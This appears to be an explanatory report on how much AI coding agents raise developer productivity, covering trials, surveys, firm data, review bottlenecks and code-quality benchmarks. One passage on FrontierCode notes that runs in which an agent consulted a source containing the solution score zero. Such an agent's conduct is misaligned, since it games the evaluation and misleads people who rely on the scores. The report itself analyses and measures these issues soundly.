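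The chat records suggest that one reason was that the engineers asked the agent to make every change, even adding or removing a comma, and it often regenerated large parts of the program in response. Its first answers were often a good start, but it drifted away from correct solutions as the conversations grew longer. After the second day, the three remaining engineers still leaned slightly towards agreeing that the agent had sped up their work.

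The result is weak evidence about the strongest agents available in late 2026. Because the company's customer data was confidential, the engineers used an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on a single local processor. They also wrote in a specialized robot language, and the agent couldn't see the simulation they normally used to check a robot's movements. The study had only four participants, so it is best read as a warning that buying an agent does not by itself save time.

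### Estimates from surveys, transcripts and merged code

As trials have become harder to run, researchers have turned to methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. These methods produce much larger estimates of the time saved than trials do.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast at their tasks. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One version asked how many months it would have taken to deliver work of equal value without AI, and another asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire.

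The answers to the different questions were moderately consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users may have been the most likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller value gains than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

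METR also tried to estimate time savings without asking people. A METR researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript, left out failed or abandoned work, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same result by hand. The researcher compared that estimate with the time the person spent, measured by counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another.

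The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound, for several reasons. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is at most 2.5 times as productive over the whole day. The staff were specialists who would have been quicker than a typical engineer. In most of the 34 cases where people had made their own estimates, the model's estimates were higher.

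The timing method may also inflate the savings. If a developer reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing, most of that time goes uncounted. The method is therefore likely to make people look faster if they review less or review outside Claude Code.

The person with the largest time saving also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents on active days, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 for the others. Much of the time saving may come from running agents in parallel. If so, METR's trials could have missed it because they looked at one issue at a time.

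Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had three models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours. The share was 2% a year earlier, though that was only two of 101 totals, and about 1% in the second half of 2025.

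The data show a clear change in early 2026, but not how much time the engineers saved. The three models ranked the pull requests similarly by size, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats its figures as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently, rather than writing the same code by hand.

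All these methods can miss work that AI creates for other people. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, asked respondents how many hours their coding agent had saved or added. The question left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. Even in their own work, 18% of respondents mentioned the time needed to verify output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved.

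### Why a large speed gain can be worth little

The survey respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value, as one would expect when AI changes which tasks people take on. METR (2026) shows that the speed gain then depends on which list of tasks one uses. For the old tasks, the ones a person would have done without AI, the calculation is how many times longer they take by hand than with AI. For the new tasks, the ones the person chooses once AI is available, it is the same ratio, but with a different list. Under certain assumptions, the value gain lies between the two:

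speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take one hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. The engineer's old daily output, four documents and four-fifths of a pull request, would now take 4.8 hours, so the speed gain on old tasks is 1.67 times. Still dividing the day equally, the engineer now produces four documents and four pull requests, which would take 24 hours without AI, so the speed gain on new tasks is three times. If documents and pull requests matter equally, and neither is much use without the other, the value gain is about 2.2 times.

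The gap can be much wider. Suppose the payroll developer spends her 40-hour week fixing important problems, work worth 100 points to her company. An agent can't speed up that work, but it can build a set of charts in four hours that would have taken her 80. The charts are nice to have and worth 15 points.

| Work | Hours spent | Hours by hand | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important fixes, before AI | 40 | 40 | 100 |
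| Important fixes, with AI available | 36 | 36 | 90 |
| Charts made by the agent | 4 | 80 | 15 |

Her new week's work would have taken 116 hours by hand, so she can truthfully report being 2.9 times as fast. The value of her week's work has risen 5%, from 100 points to 105. If the charts were worth only 8 points, the week's work would be worth less than before, but she would still be 2.9 times as fast.

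METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks people do only because AI has made them quick. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them started building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. In one person's own review of eight pull requests in the transcript study, tasks done only because of AI made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken by hand.

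The inequality holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. The first METR trial casts doubt on the first condition. People may not meet the second either, for instance if they use agents because they enjoy it or because their employer expects it. In the developer's case, spending time on the charts worth 8 points would be such a mistake, and her value gain would fall below even the speed gain on her old tasks.

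Kwa used a related model to ask what a large increase in code is worth. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else they do, such as planning experiments and writing:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

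This estimate hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for less work of other kinds. For elasticities between 0.5 and 2, the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move the hours they save into other work, which also raises their output.

The estimate is more sensitive to what the code is like. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 lowers the estimate to about two. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 but says that others at METR disagree. Like the earlier example, the model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. Code that nobody needed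 would also count towards the eightfold increase.

### Why the results are hard to combine

These studies measure too many different things to be averaged. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different markers of productivity or related outcomes, including lines of code, merged pull requests, bugs, satisfaction and stress. The median paper used only about five or six.

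Researchers have no standard way to measure even task completion time. Some measured it in seconds or hours. Others asked developers to estimate a percentage, rate their agreement with a statement, or talk about it in an interview. Wittig and colleagues concluded that such results can usually be compared only by direction (faster or slower), not by size. Rating scales can leave even the direction unclear, because a developer who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may have noticed no change or may have become slower.

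The studies also differ in how they treat factors that could change the result, such as a developer's experience or the difficulty of the task. The review found 44 such factors among the 27 papers that studied productivity explicitly. The median paper discussed one, while METR's first trial discussed 21.

In those 27 papers, 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of results based on objective measures. This fits the gap between felt and measured speed in METR's first trial, but it is weaker evidence because the perceptions and the objective measures often come from different people doing different work. When METR published its survey, it knew of only one study, its own trial of early 2025, that had compared perceived and objective results for the same developers on the same measure.

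## Why much more code becomes only a little more software

Developers who adopt AI agents write several times as much code as before, but the amount of software they finish rises far less. Researchers have found this in public projects and inside companies, although their estimates differ widely. Their usual explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release what the agents write, and can't do this work much faster than before.

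### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues counted six kinds of weekly output for each developer on GitHub. They compared each count with the developer's average over the 11 weeks before adoption, then subtracted the change for the matched developer from a year earlier. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, after the first burst of experimenting.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
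|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | +30% |

The researchers add up the effects because developers usually keep their older tools when they take up a newer one. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, about 140% once interactive agents join it, and about 180% with autonomous agents as well. With all three, a developer works on about 50% more projects and publishes about 30% more releases. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers went through all these steps.

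The 741% increase in lines came from interactive agents, though some accounts credit it to autonomous agents, including Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026). The effects of the two kinds of agent are hard to separate because people who adopt an autonomous agent also use interactive ones about five times as much as before. Demirer and colleagues credited autonomous agents only with the work in pull requests that those agents had opened, and counted changes in the developers' other work as the effect of interactive agents.

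These percentages describe the average developer, not total output. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110. Their average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. This matters because the least active developers gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

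Some of the increase might have happened without AI, since developers tend to try new tools when they have a lot to do. The researchers checked this with two products without AI. Among subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, commits jumped at first and soon fell back. Among developers who took up Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different machines, commits settled about 23% higher. Docker itself may have caused some of that rise, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that busy periods could explain. The effect of interactive agents was more than four times as large.

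The true gain in finished software could be larger than the small rise in releases suggests. A team that publishes an update every month may keep to that schedule while putting twice as much into each one. The release figures also cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which for Claude Code was 2,800 of about 17,300 adopters. They leave out anyone whom AI helped to publish software for the first time. Project counts have a similar weakness, because a developer who works on one product all year contributes to one project however much she gets done.

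The result also varied by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted Codex, even though the Codex adopters changed almost nine times as many lines as before. This may be because the tools differ or because they attract different developers.

### More apps without more use

Developers can release software that nobody uses. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, though that growth began in 2024, before agents were common. New apps on Google Play had long been declining and reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for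 desktop software, showed no acceleration.

The researchers then added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals stayed flat or fell in the three stores with usable figures. A larger share of new apps also had almost no audience. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86% on the App Store during 2025, and the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31% on Chrome.

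The additional apps may be worse than earlier ones, or they may be just as good but users have no more time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and they had barely a year of data on apps from the agent era. Ratings and downloads are rough guides to value. An app that a developer builds for herself and five colleagues might save them hours every week and still show almost no downloads or ratings. App stores also contain none of the software that companies write for their own use.

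### The same narrowing inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. Its August version draws on about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including commits, task updates and calendar entries. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some companies than at others. Chen and Stratton used this variation in timing in a difference-in-differences design.

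Coding assistants (autocomplete and chat tools) had small effects. Firms that adopted them produced 12% more lines of code, 9% more commits and 5% more pull requests, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects, with increases of 30% in lines of code, 20% in commits and 23% in pull requests.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the issues each firm resolved and the "epics" (whole features or projects) it completed. An issue is resolved once the code is in use. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimates rule out an increase in output above 12%.

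The number of issues could have stayed flat while engineers got more done, if each issue had become larger. Chen and Stratton therefore trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no sign that the average had changed. Firms could also have kept output steady with fewer people. The data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but a fall of up to 13.8% in the employment of engineers remains possible. Some firms may therefore have used part of the gain to employ fewer engineers.

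The clearest change after firms adopted agents was in code review. Reviews took longer, a larger share of code changes needed revisions, and reviewers left more comments. Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026, and Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after firms adopt agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
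|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished issues | No significant change | +14%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56% |
| Comments per change | More | +39% |

A pull request that used to wait a day for approval would now wait more than a day and a half. This is because code waits about 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then takes about 59% longer.

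In the newer data, finished issues rose 14%, which is above the 12% ceiling from the August results, so agents may now be adding somewhat more to companies' output than they did at first. Finished issues still rose less than half as much as pull requests.

In a summary of an earlier version of the research, Jellyfish suggests other reasons why faster coding might not produce more features. Developers may spend the time they save on extra tests or on fixing old code. Many companies also give AI low-risk maintenance work before they trust it with features that customers will see. And for many teams, writing code was never the slowest step. These explanations can all be true alongside longer reviews, but the longer reviews are direct evidence of a delay, while Jellyfish's explanations are conjectures.

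### Why the two sets of estimates differ

Developers in Demirer and colleagues' study changed 741% more lines of code with interactive agents, while firms in Chen and Stratton's study added 30% more. Several differences in method widen the gap between these estimates.

The first study dates adoption from when an individual starts using the tool, and the second from when the firm does. A firm's average includes engineers who rarely or never use the tool. If a firm has 200 equally productive engineers, and 50 of them start using an agent and double their commits, the firm's total commits rise by 25%.

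People who choose to adopt a tool are also likely to be the ones it suits. Demirer and colleagues identified Claude Code users by the settings file that developers add to a project for the agent to read, so these users had already put some effort into making the tool work. Their commits rose by 199%, compared with 43% for users of Copilot's interactive agent. The researchers can't tell how much of that gap comes from the tools and how much from the people.

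Public code also differs from company code. A typical agent adopter in the public data had made only two or three commits a week, so going from two to four would count as a 100% increase. Many public projects are small and their owners can merge changes without approval, whereas a company's payroll system has existing customers and often requires a colleague to approve each change.

Only Chen and Stratton's study accounts for that colleague's time, because it uses totals for the firm. If an engineer's agent opens ten more pull requests and her teammates stop their own work to read them, those totals reflect the teammates' lost work. A study of individual adopters would count the ten pull requests but not that loss.

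Chen and Stratton's estimates may also be too low, because employees of firms that had not officially adopted AI could have used it anyway. That would shrink the difference between the groups. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing against developers from a year earlier.

The estimates therefore measure different things. An enthusiastic individual may well write eight times as much code, while a company that buys licenses for its staff should expect an increase closer to the 30% to 44% in the firm data. In both cases, the increase is much smaller at later stages of development.

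### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Demirer and colleagues use one for each stage between lines of code and releases. In simplified notation:

Y = [aX^r + (1−a)H^r]^(1/r), where r = (s−1)/s

Y is the stage's output, X is the code from the previous stage, and H is the human effort that goes into reviewing that code and fitting it together. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the stage depends on incoming code, and s is the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort. When s is very low, extra code is almost useless without people to review it and fit it together.

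Demirer and colleagues estimated that s is about 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. To illustrate, if a is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1. If the amount of code then doubles, X^r falls to 2^(−3), or 0.125. The sum inside the brackets becomes 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5, or 0.5625, and raising it to the power −1/3 gives an output of 1.21, an increase of 21%.

| Code | Human effort | Output |
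|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

After the first doubling, more code adds almost nothing. As X grows, its term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and leaves only the human term, so more code alone can never raise output by more than about 26%. Doubling human effort as well raises output to 2.5 times its original level.

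The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity s. With the same weight, output could at most double if s were 0.5, or grow eightfold if it were 0.75. If s is 1 or above, there is no ceiling, because enough code can make up for any shortage of people.

Demirer and colleagues actually estimated the weight on incoming code at about 0.75. That raises the limit for a single stage to 59%, but in their model a line of code passes through five further stages before it becomes part of a release, and some of the gain disappears at each. Applying their formula stage by stage gives these predictions for tools that only help to write lines:

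| Output | Autocomplete: predicted | Autocomplete: measured | Interactive agents: predicted | Interactive agents: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% | +58% | +187% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The close match for autocomplete is weak evidence for the formula, because the researchers chose the two values to fit those five numbers. The agents are a better test. Interactive agents produced more than three times as many lines as autocomplete did, but the formula predicts almost the same gain in releases, because by that point extra lines add almost nothing. The measured gain was about twice the prediction. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help with later steps, such as summarizing a change or finding the context a reviewer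 needs.

If that is right, the formula should work better when it starts from a later stage of the process. Given the measured 65% rise in pull requests, it predicts a 21% rise in releases, close to the 20% in the data, though it overstates the rise in projects. But it predicts that even an unlimited supply of lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Where a tool helps in the process can therefore matter more than how much it produces.

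Demirer and colleagues call their formula "highly stylized" and don't claim to have identified the real production process. The formula attributes the whole narrowing to scarce human effort, but wordy or trivial code would produce a similar pattern. If an agent writes 300 lines where a person would have written 100, lines triple and nothing else changes, even if reviewers have time to spare. The researchers reply that the gains also shrink between commits and releases, where wordiness matters less. Chen and Stratton supply the missing evidence with review times, which show code waiting for people.

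### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The eightfold rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic is far larger than the increase in the firm data. Merged code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. Claude's share of the merged code grew from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026.

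Anthropic's eightfold rise is about the same as that of the interactive agent users studied by Demirer and colleagues, who changed 8.4 times as many lines but published only 20% more releases. Anthropic doesn't report how many more products or features it finished. It calls its figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity rather than quality.

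Some of the additional code was clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. But no company would probably have assigned someone to it for that long, so the estimate is a poor guide to what the fixes were worth.

Kwa estimates that this code multiplies research output by about 2.8, or roughly doubles it if AI code is wordier. Both estimates are far above the 26% ceiling in the worked example, although Kwa's calculation and the example both use an elasticity of substitution.

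The two elasticities measure different things. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity measures how far more incoming code can make up for a shortage of effort in reviewing and combining it, which is one stage of production. Kwa's covers a researcher's whole job and measures how far more coding can make up for less planning, writing and discussion. A company could have a low elasticity of the first kind and a high one of the second if, for example, its researchers found many worthwhile uses for extra code but each piece still needed careful review.

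The models also rest on different assumptions about people's time, and this explains most of the gap between their results. Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages fixed, which they acknowledge is a significant simplification. Kwa lets researchers move the hours they save on coding into their other work. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's week and now fills almost none of it, she can do nearly twice as much of everything else. Even at an elasticity of 0.3, close to Demirer and colleagues' value, Kwa's model gives 2.56 times as much output. The last row of the worked example, with ten times the code and twice the human effort, gives almost the same figure.

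Kwa doubts that the elasticity is that low at Anthropic. At 0.3, an eightfold increase in code would require researchers to write code about 114 times as fast while spending only 3.5% of their time on coding. Kwa thinks 0.5 or higher is realistic. Kwa's argument is about the mix of tasks in a researcher's job, so it does not contradict an estimate of 0.25 for the stages of software production.

Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version of their paper that firms cut coding labor by 23% and increased review labor by 43%. Firms are therefore not holding review effort fixed, although one model assumes they do. But the number of issues they finished rose by only 14%, far less than the doubling that might occur if any hour saved on coding were as good as an hour of review.

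The gain shrinks further when the product is an AI model, because progress also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that if each researcher produced 2.8 times as much, AI research and development as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

At Anthropic, as at other firms, human review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code grew. The company compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much faster the whole can become. If writing the payroll fix and reviewing it each take half the total time, instant coding makes the whole job only twice as fast. Anthropic's staff also now come up with many more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

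### What would loosen the bottleneck

Woodruff describes how Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years under two different assumptions about code review. If review continues at its present pace, their model projects that software output will rise by 58% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, the projected rise is 341%. Such long projections depend heavily on the model, but the difference between them gives companies a strong reason to look for faster ways to review code.

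Many firms have started with AI review tools. Gergely reports in *New trend*, an issue of the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, that these tools boomed after engineering directors began describing review as the bottleneck in early 2026. In the November data, 79% of firms had already adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing and approval took longer than before. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks every proposed change, but human review still became a bottleneck.

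Hiring more reviewers adds capacity slowly because a reviewer needs to know the code. In 83% of reviews at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the reviewer was already familiar with the code. If firms had picked reviewers at random, the share would have been 17%. Even a skilled new engineer can't take on half of the payroll team's reviews in her first week. Review capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of a system, and that number could shrink if agents write most of the changes.

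Teams can also make each review easier. Better code from the agent needs fewer rounds of revision, and a test can answer a question that a reviewer would otherwise have to answer by reading the code. Woodruff recommends that developers generate less code, keep each change small and read it through before asking a colleague to review it. These steps move some work back to developers, so they will seem to save less time on coding even if the team finishes more work.

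A more drastic measure is to accept fewer changes. The essay *the final bottleneck* argues that when one part of a process becomes much faster, a team has to restrict what goes into it. The open-source project Pi, for example, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. This protects the reviewers' time, but the project may turn away good work from newcomers.

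At the other extreme, *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people can, and should take it over completely. Monperrus calls it a dead end to have agents write code that humans must still review, because the humans can't keep up and their approval offers little assurance. In the formula, his proposal would remove human effort from the review stage, and with it that stage's ceiling.

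Woodruff draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the firm data. Many more changes arrived for review, and more of them needed correction, yet bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. He takes the review delay as a sign that reviewers are catching problems, and fears that companies will respond by approving changes automatically or setting targets for approval time. Bug reports are an incomplete test of his argument because they can miss serious failures and faults nobody has found yet.

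Even if review were instant, other steps would still hold work back. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, testing, legal compliance and release procedures. It cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams. Activity on separate branches was very high, but the rate at which work passed through the main code was flat or falling. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, review and security had replaced coding as the steps that slow her team down. She also mentioned the systems that build and test each change, which have more to process when agents write more code.

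Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes on more of these later steps. Each generation of tools in their study reached further along the process than the one before. Eastwood describes a similar expectation in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* and advises managers to find out in the meantime where AI can help. Making good use of AI may require changes to jobs as well as tools. People interviewed at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reported that AI was often most useful where their company had redesigned jobs and working arrangements to suit it. All 58 companies were Anthropic customers, and interviews can't establish how much the reorganizing itself contributed.

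## The quality of code that agents write

When firms adopt agents, reviewers send back a larger share of the code changes they receive. Some of those changes don't work, while others work but would cause trouble later. An agent's fix to the payroll export could include every employee and still ignore the team's conventions, make the next change harder, or let one company download another's salaries. Researchers measure these kinds of quality in different ways:

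| Quality | Usual measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The code works | Automated tests | Tests can miss faults or reject correct code |
| It fits the project | Maintainers, the people who run a project, say whether they would merge it | Maintainers disagree with each other, and their time is expensive |
| It is easy to change later | A program counts warnings, complexity and repeated lines | The counts only approximate the effort of a later change |
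| It is secure | Scanners or experts look for ways to attack it | Scanners raise false alarms, and nobody can count flaws that are still unknown |

Agents do best on tests. They do less well at writing code that fits a project and keeps it easy to change. The evidence on security is limited.

### Passing the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. On a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

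OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct code. Others checked too little and passed incomplete fixes. The payroll test with five employees, for instance, would pass a fix that crashes when the list is empty.

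### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgments. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were failing good patches, and found that they rarely were. The patches came from four Claude models and GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

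The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection may sometimes reflect one reviewer's taste. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, for example, its adjusted score is 50%.

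Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all 95 issues, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged them than when tests did.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.
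- The patch broke something else in the project.
- The patch didn't properly fix the issue, even though it passed the tests.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would have failed the tests with earlier models were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models.

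A strict reviewer might reject a nearly finished patch over a small point, so METR also counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human developers, couldn't revise their patches after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems.

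Some conditions favored the agents. Maintainers did not count a lack of new tests against a patch, and the issues were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. People may also have had an advantage, because a maintainer could have recognized a patch that the project had merged years earlier.

Agents' pull requests fare better in ordinary use. Watanabe and colleagues, cited in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents*, found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. A developer had chosen each task and could correct the agent's work before submitting it and again after review. The merge rate therefore measures what a developer and an agent achieve together, while METR's study measures the agent's first attempt.

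### Newer models and stricter standards

The newest model METR tested dates from September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The best evidence on 2026 models comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from projects they maintain. Each task took its author more than 40 hours to prepare.

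FrontierCode grades several aspects of a patch. Ordinary tests check that the code works, and commands check that it builds and meets the project's formatting rules. Limits on the number of files and lines changed catch agents that change more than they need to. A language model judges whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault.

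One task shows how code can work without fitting the project. The agent had to write a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if the team later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the patch.

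A patch that fails any such requirement, called a blocker, scores zero. A patch that passes all the blockers earns points for the other things it does well. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter grading. Its reference solutions changed 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

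| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These scores differ from merge rates because a mergeable patch can lose points for style. The share of patches that clear every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that Cognition reports a pass rate separately. Cognition also gives zero to runs in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

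Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private company code, so they couldn't have seen the solutions online. The tasks included billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. The best of eight combinations of model and tool, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. But there were only ten tasks, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result considerably.

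Both benchmarks use difficult tasks and come from companies with a commercial interest in coding AI. They show that strong 2026 models still often produce unacceptable work when nobody corrects them. They can't show whether METR's maintainers would now accept most patches for ordinary issues, because nobody has repeated METR's test with the newer models.

### Warnings and complexity after adoption

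Some problems appear only as changes accumulate, so a reviewer judging one patch at a time can miss them. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a difference-in-differences design to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't visibly adopted it. The study dated adoption from the first Cursor settings file in each project.

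The researchers measured quality with SonarQube, a program that examines code without running it and warns of possible faults in reliability, maintainability and security. It also calculates "cognitive complexity", an estimate of how hard the code is to understand. Each condition or loop raises the estimate, and one inside another raises it more.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* used the same method to study projects that began receiving pull requests from agents, mostly in mid-2025. In 401 projects, the agent was the first AI tool to leave visible traces. Another 117 had already used an AI-based code editor. The table shows the average change after adoption, and asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant.

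| Measure | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

Projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted through the six months of follow-up.
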